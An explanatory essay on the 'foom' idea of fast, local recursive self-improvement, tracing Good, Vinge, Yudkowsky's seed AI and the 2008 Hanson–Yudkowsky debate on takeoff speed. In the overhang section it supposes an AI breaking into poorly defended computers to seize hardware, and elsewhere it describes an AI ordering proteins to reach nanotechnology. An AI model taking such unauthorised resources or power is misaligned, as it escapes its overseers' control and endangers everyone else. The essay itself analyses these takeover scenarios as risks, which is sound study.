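# Foom and fast recursive self-improvement: the argument, its predictions, and how they have fared

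## What is foom, and where did the idea come from?

Foom is a hypothetical event in which a single artificial intelligence (AI) improves itself so fast that within weeks, or even hours, it goes from modest ability to far surpassing humanity as a whole. The word imitates the whoosh of something catching fire. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky made the fullest case for it in late 2008, in a blog debate with the economist Robin Hanson, who expected AI to advance more gradually, with many groups contributing at once. Nothing like today's AI systems existed then. The argument has become a practical one because these systems do part of the work of building their successors.

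Yudkowsky defined the claim in a post of 1 December 2008, reprinted in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). He wrote that at some point in the development of AI there would probably be "a fast, local increase in capability". By "fast" he meant weeks or hours rather than years or decades. The resulting AI would be "way the hell smarter than anything else around", and could quickly produce technology that would take humans decades. His example was molecular nanotechnology, the manufacture of objects to atomic precision. He suggested that the AI might begin by ordering custom proteins over the Internet from a laboratory with a three-day turnaround.

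"Local" means that the jump happens inside one system or one project while the rest of the world's AI stays roughly where it was. This is a separate prediction from "fast". Progress would be fast but not local if every AI developer leapt ahead in the same month by copying the same discovery, and local but not fast if one company pulled away from its rivals over fifteen years. Speed determines how long people have to react, while locality determines who holds power afterwards. Yudkowsky observed that most people who rejected the scenario rejected the speed. Hanson objected instead to the claim that the jump would be local.

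### Self-improvement and takeoff

Recursive self-improvement drives foom, and Yudkowsky explained it in the same post by comparing two requests to a capable AI. If someone asks the AI for a chess-playing program, it draws on what it knows about chess and programming, much as a human programmer would, and is itself unchanged afterward. But if someone asks for a better method of storing and retrieving memories, and the AI's own memory uses the old method, it can put the new one into its own code. It then has a better memory for everything it does next, including the search for the next improvement.

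Yudkowsky wanted to keep the term "recursive self-improvement" for a mind that rewrites the procedures it thinks with. People often told him that humanity was already improving itself, since farming had fed inventors who went on to invent more. He replied that inventing science had not rewired anybody's neurons, and that the two processes needed different names before anyone could argue about whether they behaved alike. Researchers now use the term more widely, to include AI that helps produce better AI, which then does that work better still. An AI that writes the training software for its successor would count, even if it never changes its own workings. Much of the present evidence concerns this second kind of improvement.

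Takeoff is the transition, at any speed, from roughly human-level AI to vastly superhuman AI. In a local takeoff, one project gets far ahead of the others. In a global takeoff, the whole economy of AI developers and users advances together. The two debaters took a while to settle on these terms. Hanson's post "Friendliness Factors" listed factors that let one competitor get far ahead of the rest, and Yudkowsky complained in the comments that "Local vs. Global Takeoff" would have been a clearer title.

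### From Good's machine to seed AI

The idea is much older than the word "foom". Alan Turing said in 1951 that once machines began to think, they would probably soon surpass human abilities. The statistician I. J. Good described a runaway of machine intelligence in 1959, as Muehlhauser records in *AI Risk & Opportunity* (2012), and called it an "intelligence explosion" in 1965.

*Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever. Good argued that because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines than people can. An "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow and leave human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make",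 provided it was docile enough to tell its makers how to keep it under control. He thought it more likely than not that someone would build one before 2000, and guessed that it would contain "vast artificial neural circuitry".

Good's short argument doesn't specify how long the second machine would take to design, which could be an afternoon or thirty years, or how much better it would be than the first. An explosion depends on both. Good also argued only that machines would surpass people, not that one machine would surpass all the others. His argument therefore doesn't yet include the ideas of "fast" or "local" in the sense those words had in 2008.

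Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction novelist, added the idea that self-improvement could be very fast. In March 1993, at a symposium that NASA helped to sponsor, he presented *The Coming Technological Singularity*, which popularised the word "singularity" for the moment when greater-than-human intelligence arrives and existing models of the future stop working. Vinge argued by analogy with evolution. Animals adapt hardly faster than natural selection allows, while humans can try out possibilities in their heads and solve many problems thousands of times faster. He expected minds quicker than ours to pull ahead of us in the same way, and to invent still more intelligent minds "on a still-shorter time scale". He wondered what the world would look like a month or two after the event, or even a day or two, and admitted that he had only analogies to offer. He said he would be surprised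 if it came before 2005 or after 2030.

Vinge was far less committed to a single machine. Three of his four routes to superhuman intelligence were a large computer network that "wakes up" together with its users, a close coupling of people with computers, and biological improvement of the human brain. Runaway growth in intelligence that began in a network of people and computers would be hard to call local. He suspected that amplifying human intelligence would be a much easier route than AI alone.

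Yudkowsky, who was seventeen when he began writing on the subject, introduced the idea of locality. In *Sites*, a message to a mailing list, Yudkowsky (1996) announced an essay called *Staring into the Singularity*, with the advice to "Get to the Singularity as fast as possible!" By the end of 1999 he had a design in mind, a seed AI, which he described to another list as an AI that understands its own source code and can rewrite both the code and its overall architecture. It would redesign itself to be more intelligent, use the added intelligence to redesign itself again, and continue until it reached the limits of its hardware or became clever enough to develop nanotechnology and make itself better hardware.

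In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky (1999) proposed to put this theory into practice by building a seed AI that would start out "dumber than human". He set 2010 as the target, with 2005 preferable. He chose those dates in order to finish before nanotechnological weapons arrived, and said they were not his estimate of when success was most likely. At first he thought a mind was too complex for any one project with realistic funding, so he planned for volunteers to write the core as open-source software and for an industry to grow up around it. In July 2000, he founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence with Brian and Sabine Atkins, and soon marked much of the plan obsolete. He now believed that a better understanding of seed AI might allow a private research team to build one with fewer resources.

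*Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) already contains both parts of the later definition. Yudkowsky contrasted a "slow takeoff", in which an AI takes months or years to reach superintelligence, with a "hard takeoff", in which it takes weeks or hours. He argued that a designer who wanted an AI to stay benevolent should plan for a hard takeoff, much as a bridge engineer plans for overloaded trucks. He also thought a hard takeoff was the most likely outcome, and he assumed by default that a single seed AI would gain, at least potentially, "nearly absolute physical power over our world".

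The institute, renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013, originally meant to build a self-improving AI. MIRI now says it was founded to accelerate progress towards smarter-than-human AI. Its tax filings for 2000 to 2006 stated the mission as "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence", according to the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* on the reference site Timelines. Work on Flare, a programming language intended to help, went no further than 2003. In those years Yudkowsky came to see that a superintelligence would not necessarily follow human morality, and the institute turned most of its research to that problem. He had once hoped to set off foom, but by 2008, when he argued that it could happen, he saw it mainly as a danger.

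### The debate of 2008

Hanson had started the blog *Overcoming Bias* in 2006, and Yudkowsky wrote there too. The exchange began on 12 November 2008, when Hanson imagined a company, UberTool, that owns a set of tools, each useful for improving the others. UberTool plans to keep the improvements to itself, use the improved tools to improve one another further, and emerge only when its costs are low enough to take over most of the world's industries. Hanson asked what it would take to persuade an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance and, if nothing would, why anyone should believe the same story about an AI.

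The two traded posts into December, with guest contributions from Carl Shulman and James Miller. They debated in person in 2011 at the trading firm Jane Street. In September 2013 MIRI published the whole exchange as a book of more than 700 pages. It includes a transcript of the 2011 debate, a summary by Kaj Sotala and a long technical report that Yudkowsky wrote afterwards on the economics of self-improvement.

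Hanson and Yudkowsky both expected machine intelligence to matter enormously. Hanson ranked it with the arrival of farming and of industry, each of which had sharply raised the rate of economic growth, and Yudkowsky thought that farming set "too low a standard". Neither claimed to know when machine intelligence would arrive. They disagreed about how the change would unfold and what sort of machine would bring it, and at the time they had very little evidence to go on.

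In 2008 a computer could beat the world chess champion, filter spam, rank web pages and translate a foreign news story into rough English, but each task needed its own program. No system could hold a sensible conversation on an arbitrary subject. When Yudkowsky imagined asking an AI to write a chess program, he added that this would need an AI "more sophisticated than any that currently exists", but such requests are now routine. Chan, Winter and colleagues report in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) that AI systems write most of the code at the companies that make them.

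### What a language model is

The systems that do this are large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. A large language model is a neural network, in effect a formula with billions or even trillions of adjustable numbers. It takes in text and calculates a probability for each possible next fragment. A computer picks a fragment, adds it to the text and runs the formula again, repeating this until it has produced an essay, a program or a long chain of reasoning.

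Training sets the network's numbers. A computer runs the network on an example, measures how far its prediction was from what came next, and shifts all the numbers slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this over trillions of words. The examples are the data. At first they were mostly text written by people, but models now also learn from their own attempts at problems in mathematics and programming, where a machine can check the answer. Compute is the amount of calculation this takes, and it costs money because it needs specialised chips and a lot of electricity. A single training run can last three months or more, according to Chan and colleagues. An algorithm is a step-by-step procedure, in this case the design of the network and the method for training it. A better algorithm reaches the same ability with less compute.

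A language model is very different from the seed AI described in 1999. Its source code is fairly short, and someone who understood every line would still know little about what the model can do, because its abilities lie in the numbers set by training. Today's models help improve AI mostly as human engineers do, by writing software, running experiments and preparing data for the next model.

### A milder explosion

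Chan and colleagues have this newer arrangement in mind when they write of an intelligence explosion. They define it as a dramatic acceleration of AI progress, driven by AI, that compresses years of advances into months or less. The group of 22 includes Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of neural networks, along with Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic.

The 2026 definition of an intelligence explosion sets a lower bar than foom. Suppose that in 2028 three rival companies each make four years' worth of progress in eight months because their models have taken over most of the research. This would meet the 2026 definition, but it would not be foom, because it took eight months and no single system left the others behind. The resulting models might also fall well short of outclassing everything on Earth. A change on that timescale would fall under "slow takeoff"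 in Yudkowsky's 2001 table. Foom would easily meet the 2026 definition, so evidence against the milder explosion also counts against foom, but evidence for the milder explosion would leave most of Yudkowsky's claim unproven.

Chan and colleagues focus on a software-driven intelligence explosion, which comes from better algorithms, data and code without more or better chips. They single it out for its speed. A developer can use an improved model in the next round of research almost immediately, whereas building the factories and data centres for better hardware usually takes years.

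## Why would a self-improving AI become far more capable all at once?

Yudkowsky's argument for foom also relied mainly on software, though extra hardware could speed up the process. He made it in three posts on 1–3 December 2008, "Recursive Self-Improvement", "Hard Takeoff" and "Permitted Possibilities and Locality", which *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* reprints. He argued that a mind able to redesign itself would probably either stall or improve very quickly, and that it would keep most of its gains to itself. He also listed several things that could make its progress jump even without self-improvement.

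### Five levels of design

Yudkowsky treated evolution, human thought and AI all as optimisation, his term for the search for better designs. The speed of a search depends on how many good improvements are within reach, how much computing power or how many trials the searcher has, and how well it uses them.

He sorted the work behind any achievement into five levels. An engineer who designs a bridge uses knowledge of gravity. Scientists found that knowledge using methods that human brains invented, and natural selection produced those brains. He admitted that the boundaries between levels were partly arbitrary.

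| Level | What it covers | In human history |
|---|---|---|
| Metacognitive | The process that designs the mind | Natural selection, at a roughly constant pressure |
| Cognitive | The mind's own machinery, such as the circuits behind vision | Improved over hundreds of millions of years, then stayed roughly fixed for the last ten thousand |
| Metaknowledge | Knowledge of how to find things out, such as scientific method | Grew, with some large steps |
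| Knowledge | Facts and theories, such as how gravity works | Grew faster as more of it accumulated |
| Object level | Particular problems, such as building a bridge | Output grew exponentially or faster |

A change near the top of the table affects everything below it. Stronger steel helps with some bridges, while a better brain would help with bridges, steel and the scientific method. Yudkowsky used this to explain why Douglas Engelbart had not taken over the world. Engelbart invented the computer mouse and hoped to use better tools to build still better ones, but a mouse doesn't change its user's brain. Yudkowsky wrote that things might have gone differently if each click had raised Engelbart's IQ by a point.

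Human programmers do an AI's metacognitive work at first. Once the AI can rewrite its own thinking, as in Yudkowsky's example of the better memory method, work at the bottom of the table feeds back into the top, which had barely happened in human history. Such an AI has a feedback loop by definition, but the loop isn't necessarily strong. Yudkowsky used analogies to argue that it would be.

### Reinvesting the interest

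Suppose a bond pays its owner $10 a year. If the owner spends the money, the total received grows linearly, reaching $30 after three years. If the owner buys more bonds with each payment, every payment makes the next one larger. The equation y = mt, where y is the money so far, t is time and m is a constant, becomes dy/dt = my. The rate of growth now depends on how much has already accumulated, so the total grows exponentially, as with compound interest.

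In "Sustained Strong Recursion", a post of 5 December, Yudkowsky used an investment example to explain what he would count as a real loop. A friend who earns $100,000 a year buys one $10,000 bond that pays $500 a year. The friend's income rises to $100,500 and stays there, so a single purchase is not enough. The friend has to keep reinvesting meaningful amounts. With $100,000 in bonds at 5% and 80% of the interest reinvested, the holding grows by 4% a year. Yudkowsky's proposed test was to give the friend an unexpected $10,000 and see whether it makes a lasting difference to the friend's income.

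Yudkowsky applied the same test to the chip industry, because one commenter kept objecting that chip engineers already used computers to design computers. Computing power was then doubling about every eighteen months. He guessed that if Intel's engineers had to work on ten-year-old computers, the next doubling might take nineteen months instead. He had never worked at Intel and asked for corrections, and Hanson later noted that the chip expert Jed Harris seemed to disagree.

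Reinvesting the bond's interest changes the shape of its growth curve but doesn't produce an explosion. At 4% a year, money takes more than seventeen years to double. Foom requires the equivalent of an interest rate that is enormous or keeps rising. Yudkowsky expected it to rise. He thought human knowledge had grown roughly exponentially while brains stayed the same, so he reasoned that it would grow faster than exponentially if brains improved too. In a postscript, he was less sure that knowledge had grown exponentially, and doubted that humanity had learned as much since 1938 as in all earlier history. He also said he didn't think anyone could solve equations like these to describe an actual self-improving AI.

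### Fizzle or explode

Yudkowsky's central claim was that a closed loop of self-improvement should either fizzle or explode. Progress dies away if each improvement leads, on average, to less than one further improvement of the same size, and builds on itself if it leads to more than one. He thought a rise gradual enough for people to follow would require exactly the right law of diminishing returns to pass through an "extremely narrow soft-takeoff keyhole".

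Yudkowsky gave two examples of self-improvement that fizzles out. An optimising compiler translates a program into machine instructions and makes the result run faster. A programmer can run the compiler on its own code to speed it up, but it will still look for the same optimisations, so a second pass adds nothing. He then considered a compiler that normally runs out of time, and so finds more optimisations when it runs faster. If the first pass makes it 20% faster, the second brings the total to 24% and the third to 24.8%. Each gain is a fifth of the one before, and the total never passes 25%.

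The other example was EURISKO, a program that Douglas Lenat wrote in the 1980s. It used heuristics, or rules of thumb, some of which could modify heuristics, including themselves. For instance, it started with the rule "investigate extreme cases" and moved on to "investigate cases close to extremes". By Yudkowsky's account, it designed space fleets for the war game *Traveller* and became champion without having played a human before. Lenat helped by pruning its rules, but its improvements stopped leading to enough new ones to sustain its progress.

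Yudkowsky concluded that EURISKO lacked insight, the kind of abstract understanding that lets people skip most of a search. Hanson pointed out that Lenat had a different theory, which led him to start Cyc, a project to give a computer a huge stock of common-sense knowledge. EURISKO shows that a program can rewrite its own rules and still stall, but we can't tell from it what would have kept the program going.

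Yudkowsky illustrated the explosive case with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team built from layers of uranium and graphite in Chicago in 1942. When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons, some of which split other atoms. The multiplication factor, k, is the average number of neutrons from one split that go on to cause another. At a k of 0.9994 the reaction dies away unless neutrons are added from outside, while at 1.0006 it grows on its own. Fermi calculated that k would pass 1 between the fifty-sixth and fifty-seventh layers. When k reached 1.0006, the neutron intensity doubled every two minutes.

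The reactor shows that a tiny change in a smooth process can turn decay into growth, but not that the growth must be fast. In another post, Yudkowsky mentioned a sphere of plutonium in which neutron output doubles in a tenth of a second, with k again at 1.0006. Doubling takes about 1,155 rounds of splitting in both cases. A round in Fermi's pile took about a tenth of a second on average, because the reaction depended on neutrons that emerge late, while a round in the plutonium takes less than a ten-thousandth of a second. The speed therefore depends on the generation time, which is how long each round takes. If an AI needed a month to produce each improved version, its ability would take about 96 years to double at the same k.

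The value of k might also change. Fissions are much alike, but as Yudkowsky noted, an AI can't apply the same improvement to the same line of code twice and has to invent a new one each time. He called the analogy "inexact" for this reason. If improvements get harder to find, k might start above one and drift below it. Progress would then speed up for a while and level off, without k having to be delicately balanced near one. The either/or argument doesn't determine whether progress would level off near human ability or far beyond it.

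Yudkowsky had a separate reason for thinking that the keyhole was narrow. A 2008 processor could carry out about 10^15 sequential steps in a week and about 10^19 in a century. He argued that this range covers few of the powers of ten between the shortest physically meaningful time and the age of the universe. An AI that foomed at all would therefore probably do so in less than a week or more than a century, and a faster AI would overtake any that needed a century. He admitted that this was "a pretty naive version of the timescale story". It assumes that every power of ten was equally likely beforehand and that processor speed sets the pace. Neither assumption holds if the AI must wait for chip factories, laboratory experiments or people.

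Two days later, in "What I Think, If Not Why", he wrote that the core argument did not need a one-week foom and would still hold if it took two years. Allowing a foom about a hundred times slower makes the argument easier to defend, but it also gives everyone else much more time to notice and respond.

### Other sources of sudden jumps

Even without a feedback loop, progress can come in bursts. Yudkowsky used the word "cascade" for a series of developments in which each leads to the next. He guessed that in human evolution, modelling other people led to modelling oneself, which made language possible, which led to politics and made outwitting rivals more valuable. Similarly, farming kept people in one place, so they traded repeatedly, ran up debts and needed written records. A steady search can produce a sharp rise like this if it finds a series of easy improvements, each leading to the next.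 He conceded that it was very hard to predict what would cascade.

He used "insight" to mean a piece of knowledge that makes a whole class of problems easier to solve, as calculus did for physics. He illustrated the lack of insight with imaginary creatures that evolve the ability to add five to things, and later the ability to add six to odd numbers. They never evolve general addition, which would handle all the cases at once, because the special cases already cover nearly everything they meet.

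The most important insight for an AI would be a working grasp of AI theory. Yudkowsky expected "the real FOOM" when an AI could rewrite the field's standard textbook, *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, because it could then improve the whole chain of ideas behind its own design. He supposed this would happen around the time the AI's general design approached human level, but said he had only an untrustworthy intuition for this. Hanson answered that insights vary greatly in scope and that there are probably many narrow ones for every broad one.

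Yudkowsky's next source of jumps was what he called an overhang, meaning existing hardware that nobody is using well. He imagined an AI on a thousand processors that would need fifty years to make the changes it has planned. It then breaks into poorly defended computers across the Internet, or legally earns money to rent more computers. Even if ten thousand times the computing power made it only ten times faster, the fifty years would shrink to five, and each later improvement to its code would have more effect because it would run on far more hardware. He compared this to piling more uranium onto a reactor that had been just short of critical.

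He also thought there was an overhang of speed. Neurons fire about a hundred times a second, while the processors of 2008 ran at two billion cycles a second. He suspected that a mid-sized cluster with the right program could think much faster than a person, even if its total computing power was smaller than a brain's. Another overhang might be the experimental data that scientists had collected but not used efficiently.

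An overhang exists only if the first capable AI needs a small part of the available hardware. Yudkowsky believed it would, guessing in a comment that a desktop computer, perhaps even one from 1996, could run a mind roughly as formidable as a human's. He added that there were "no real numbers behind it". If the first such AI already fills the largest machines its makers can afford, there is little more hardware for it to take over. Yudkowsky agreed that an AI that already used huge amounts of hardware, or gained little from more, could not foom just by getting a hundred times as much.

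The last item on his list was "magic", by which he meant methods nobody has thought of yet. Victorians might have predicted flying machines, but few would have predicted nanotechnology. A mind cleverer than ours and looking for shortcuts should surprise us at least as much. This is a good reason to be very uncertain about a smarter mind, but we can infer little from it about how long it would take to build one.

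Yudkowsky offered these as alternatives, any of which might be enough for a sudden takeoff, and having several independent routes to that conclusion makes the argument stronger. But he also listed "roughness", the uneven spacing of good ideas, which can just as easily mean that a long hard stretch follows an easy one. Cascades and insights had happened throughout human history without taking one group from obscurity to world domination in weeks. They make smooth progress unlikely, but they don't determine how fast or how large any jump would be.

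He also didn't believe that any mathematics could forecast the course of a hard takeoff, because there were so many bottlenecks and windfalls, and a feedback loop to amplify each of them. So he would "stick to qualitative predictions". Yet his forecast of "weeks or hours" was quantitative, and he gave other figures when Hanson pressed him. He suggested, without offering a calculation, that people might spend some years pushing an AI to the critical point, after which it would improve by a factor of between a hundred and a million before it had nanotechnology.

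### The evidence from evolution

Yudkowsky's main evidence that improvement would not stop early came from the evolution of the human brain. By his figures, the human brain is about three times as large as one would expect in a primate of our size, and the prefrontal cortex about six times. A human brain has roughly four times the volume of a chimpanzee's, but people can build things that no chimpanzee could understand. If each step up in intelligence had needed ten times the resources of the last, human brains should have been far larger or taken far longer to evolve. Yudkowsky pointed out that evolution did not take ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as from *Homo habilis* to *Homo erectus*.

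He inferred that a blind search under constant pressure had met no diminishing returns on the way to human intelligence. He also thought that such a large gap in achievement, despite a small gap in anatomy, "lightly" suggested a threshold, as if adding the last gear had made a machine far more powerful. He warned that many small changes could have produced the same result over the several million years that separate the two species, and that the comparison might not apply to AIs that programmers build.

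The comparison counts against the idea that intelligence hits a limit below the human level, or that reaching that level takes a brain thousands of times larger than an ape's. The claim about diminishing returns is weaker, because it assumes that selection pressure stayed constant. Stronger selection could hide diminishing returns by keeping progress steady even as improvements became harder. Yudkowsky allowed that selection on brains may have intensified in the human line, but he replied that it had not become anything like a thousand times stronger. Hanson thought a fourfold difference in brain size was "far from sufficient" to settle the matter.

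It is also hard to say how much of the gap in achievement comes from the brain. In Yudkowsky's own table, the cognitive level stayed roughly fixed for ten thousand years while people went from simple farming to computers. Most of the difference in achievement between a modern engineer and a chimpanzee therefore arose at the levels below, from knowledge that many people had built up and passed on. A better brain made this possible, but the gap in achievement doesn't show how much the brain changed.

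Evolution tries small variations on what already exists, whereas engineers can look further and may take the easiest large improvements first, leaving the hard ones for later. Yudkowsky called this possibility a fairy tale, partly because it seemed to require the easy improvements to run out at or below the human level. That is a fair objection to the claim that AI must stop near the human level, but it doesn't show that progress beyond it would be fast.

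Evolution offers no direct evidence about minds more capable than ours, because it has produced none. Yudkowsky argued instead from the flaws of human brains. Neurons run at less than a millionth of the speed of transistors, and people spend much of their thinking time on red herrings and silly ideas. He estimated that correcting such flaws could speed up the mental part of science at least a thousandfold. Hanson replied that he could tell a car's bumper was too heavy without having any idea how to make a car. The brain's flaws suggest that better minds are possible, but how fast an AI could improve depends on how hard the improvements are to find.

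### Why the gain would stay in one system

Yudkowsky argued that one AI would leave the others behind because AIs would find it hard to trade improvements. Suppose two AIs with different designs each see an apple for the first time. Each forms its own concept of the apple and builds further ideas on it, and neither can use the other's ideas without a translation. He observed that researchers in 2008 hardly ever reused what another program had learned. A chess programmer could get a database of past games, but had no ready-made understanding of chess to plug in.

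He expected changes to an AI's code to transfer even less well, since a modification that suits one AI may not work in another with a different design. A few general algorithms might spread. But AIs that could understand such an algorithm and adapt it to themselves would already be doing AI theory, and he thought the takeoff should have begun by then. At the start, each AI would mostly keep the benefits of its own improvements, including the further improvements they made possible.

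He gave a similar reason for doubting that a crowd of specialised AIs would advance together. Biological research, for example, draws on so many mental abilities that a machine that could do it should be able to learn many other jobs too, just as an economy that can make toasters could also make light bulbs. He also doubted that many minds could match one large one, since four chimpanzees together can't do what one human can, and ten thousand researchers can't do in a year what a hundred can do in a century. If that holds for AI, adding hardware to a single mind would achieve more than running many small ones, although his evidence came only from animals and human organisations.

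The case for locality depended heavily on what AI research looked like in 2008. Yudkowsky acknowledged this and left it to his opponents to show why the future would be different. The case also leaves out simpler ways for gains to spread. A rival who buys, steals or finds a leaked copy of a complete AI gets its code and everything it has learned, with the parts already working together. Engineers can also take an idea from one company to another and rebuild it there. Neither route requires translating between minds, so the leader would have to rely on secrecy or on improving too fast for rivals to catch up.

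Locality therefore depends partly on speed. Rivals would have almost no time to copy anything during a foom of a few days, but they might have plenty during one that took two years. Hanson remarked that a two-year foom might give the world a year to destroy the AI, and Yudkowsky answered that keeping a project secure for two years "may be difficult but is hardly unheard-of".

He also argued that people would fall behind even if he was wrong about trade between AIs. If AIs shared their improvements and advanced as a group, people still could not install the new algorithms in their own brains. Scanned brains running as programs would also be hard to upgrade, because nobody designed the human brain for upgrades. In this version, no single AI has to win, and the takeoff could be global in the sense that Hanson expected.

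## Why did others expect AI to advance gradually?

Hanson expected a global takeoff because he thought complicated things improve through a great many small gains, made by many people who learn from one another. A decade later, Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, argued that progress would be gradual for a different reason. He thought a slightly worse version of any very powerful AI should come first, and that it would already change the world. Neither expected change to be slow in the ordinary sense.

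### UberTool and Engelbart

Tools often help to improve one another, as they did at UberTool, a firm Hanson imagined. When such a cycle is short and each tool helps the next a lot, the whole set can improve quickly for a while. But Hanson thought these bursts usually ended soon. By his count, no more than three in human history had substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy, so an investor in UberTool would want to know why its burst would last.

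In the debate between Hanson and Yudkowsky, the nearest real example of recursive self-improvement was Douglas Engelbart's work. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to create a rapidly improving set of tools, and he led a skilled team that tried to do it. In 1968 the team showed a thousand computer professionals in San Francisco a mouse, hypertext, email and video conferencing. Hanson asked what odds anyone should have given this team of taking over the world, since it had such a long lead in the most powerful technology of the century. The tools did not make the team radically productive, even at improving tools, and the team broke up after Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s.

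Hanson didn't think Engelbart had missed a crucial idea, and doubted that seeing modern software would have helped him much. Most tools also need "thousands of small insights", which usually build up across a large community of makers and users. A team that keeps its work to itself, as UberTool planned to, gives up most of that help.

Yudkowsky replied that a computer mouse leaves its user's brain unchanged. That is a real difference between Engelbart's tools and a self-improving AI, but better minds may also need thousands of small insights. If they do, an AI working alone would have to find those insights itself, and would need some way of testing them without a crowd of users.

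### Minds and cities

In a February 2010 post, Hanson compared minds with cities. The land in and around New York was worth an estimated $28 trillion in 2006, mainly because people want to be near the other people there, and nobody understands in any depth why cities work so well. Hanson imagined a group of geniuses who discover a mathematical theory of cities and use it to design a far better one. They sell the land for trillions, spend the money on better theory and designs, and finally build a war machine that enslaves everyone else.

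Hanson compared minds to cities. He argued that nobody worries about one city suddenly becoming vastly better than the rest, because a good city depends mostly on getting many details right, and new technology improves cities bit by bit. He thought minds were also full of parts that depend on one another in intricate ways, so nobody would ever know enough to redesign one from scratch.

He had given an economist's version of the same idea in *Economics Of The Singularity*, published in IEEE Spectrum in 2008. A tractor can have thousands of parts, so even a spectacular improvement in one usually makes the tractor only a little better. Systems with more parts should improve more smoothly, and the world economy has more parts than anything else people have made.

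Hanson distinguished a mind's architecture, its most important and least modular features, from its content, its many small modular ones. He thought foom required a rapid series of powerful architectural insights. Twenty insights that each doubled an AI's effectiveness would make it about a million times more effective, which he considered nowhere near enough. He guessed that an unimportant AI would have to grow by more than twenty orders of magnitude, or about sixty-six doublings (he rounded this to sixty), before it could take over the world. Yudkowsky thought that figure made sense only if it included the gains an AI would make after it had nanotechnology.

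The comparison with cities is persuasive only if minds are mostly detail. Yudkowsky believed that intelligence was mostly a matter of architecture, and that architecture was mostly a matter of deep insight. Hanson could cite the AI research he had seen, in which people kept rearranging a few old architectural ideas in systems that knew very little. But that research had not produced a general intelligence, so it was weak evidence about what general intelligence requires.

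### Farming, industry and the next jump

Hanson did expect a sudden change in the growth of the whole economy. In his 2008 article, he divided human history into eras in which the population or the economy doubled at a fairly steady rate.

| Era | Doubling time | Speed-up over the previous era |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting and gathering | About 250,000 years | Not given |
| Farming | About 900 years | About 250 times |
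| Industry | About 15 years | About 60 times |

Hanson wrote that if another jump of similar size followed, the world economy would double every week to every month, though his own figures give a slightly slower range of about three weeks to three months. He expected the cause to be something that could replace human labour, since wages make up about two-thirds of income in rich countries. His favourite candidate was whole-brain emulation, which means running a scanned human brain as a program. Factories could make these workers far faster than people can raise and educate children, so growth would speed up even if no machine was ever cleverer than a person.

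Two jumps are very few to extrapolate from, and Hanson put the chance that the pattern would not roughly continue at between a quarter and a half. Yudkowsky objected that the growth figures all came from a world run by human brains. He asked whether a series of drugs that each added five IQ points could really lead to the same monthly doubling of the economy as a self-improving superintelligence. Hanson replied that his estimate covered whatever innovation came next, and that he was unsure which innovation would bring which growth rate. That is a reasonable way to forecast an unknown invention, but it is little help in predicting how fast a self-improving AI in particular would be.

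He also used the earlier jumps to argue that gains would spread. He asked what determines how far the best maker of lawnmowers or mobile phones gets ahead of its competitors. A few crucial design choices can give one firm a big lead, and so can early successes that make later ones easier. The lead shrinks if firms buy from one another, follow common standards or find out what their rivals are doing.

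The first living things seem to have left no trace of any competing form of life. Farming and industry had much less lopsided results, which Hanson attributed mainly to information leaking more easily. He expected this to continue with AI. Yudkowsky saw incompatible AI designs as a barrier to trade, but Hanson thought they were an early stage that most technologies go through. Inventors once tried steam-powered cars and pneumatic tubes for mail, before makers settled on a few standard designs and competed over details. Hanson estimated a less than 1% chance that a single hand-coded AI would suddenly go from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful, and he thought Yudkowsky's estimate was over 10%.

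### Testing ideas close to home

The two also disagreed about what kind of reasoning to trust. In "Test Near, Apply Far", a post of 3 December 2008, Hanson argued that people can invent theories far too easily, so they should test them on familiar cases before applying them to remote ones. Someone with a theory of how Einstein made his great discoveries should check whether it also explains ordinary insights, because there are many more of those to study. Economists had spent decades testing their ideas about growth in this way, while Yudkowsky's ideas about optimisation had no such record.

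Yudkowsky asked how this rule would have worked before humans existed. An observer who trusted only ideas already tested on the animals of the time would have had great trouble foreseeing a species that writes books and builds cities. Hanson conceded that some of these observers might not have had enough evidence to do "a decent job".

So the rule can fail for the kind of event they were arguing about. But dropping it would not have helped the observer much, because most of the countless untested theories available would have been wrong. A few days later, Yudkowsky made a stronger point about Hanson's own mathematical model of an economy with machine workers. Economists had tested their models only on economies run by people, so Hanson was also applying his ideas well beyond the cases that supported them.

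### A shared acceleration

The fullest description of Hanson's scenario in the debate comes from Yudkowsky, who listed what he thought Hanson considered the most likely course for AI:

- Many different AIs exist, each at or above human level in its own field and with good common sense there. Together they may be more capable than any person, but no single AI is.
- The AIs trade knowledge and even skills widely.
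- The AIs, their owners and the surrounding economy improve together, in a collective foom that no one system could manage alone.
- The benefits spread through a worldwide network of suppliers and trading partners, though existing people and companies may become a shrinking part of it.
- Growth looks like compound interest, as it does now, but with a much shorter doubling time.

Yudkowsky warned that he might be attacking a "straw misrepresentation" of Hanson's view, which matters for anyone scoring the forecast. He said that Hanson had misdescribed his views too, and that Hanson mostly seemed to expect brain emulations to arrive before any of this. Four days later, Hanson described a large community of AI developers who follow common standards, share content and compete for customers. He wrote that the whole AI sector might grow very quickly, but that one project would find it hard to get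 far ahead. This supports Yudkowsky's account of Hanson's views on trade and shared growth, but leaves open whether each AI would be a specialist.

### Christiano's slightly worse AI

In "Takeoff speeds" (2018), Christiano argued that before anyone builds an incredibly intelligent AI, somebody will probably build one that is slightly worse. That AI would have almost as much effect on economic growth and military power, so the most powerful AI would arrive in a world that weaker AI had already transformed. Similarly, an AI that improves itself very fast should follow one that does so more slowly. This argument doesn't depend on emulations or a theory of economic history.

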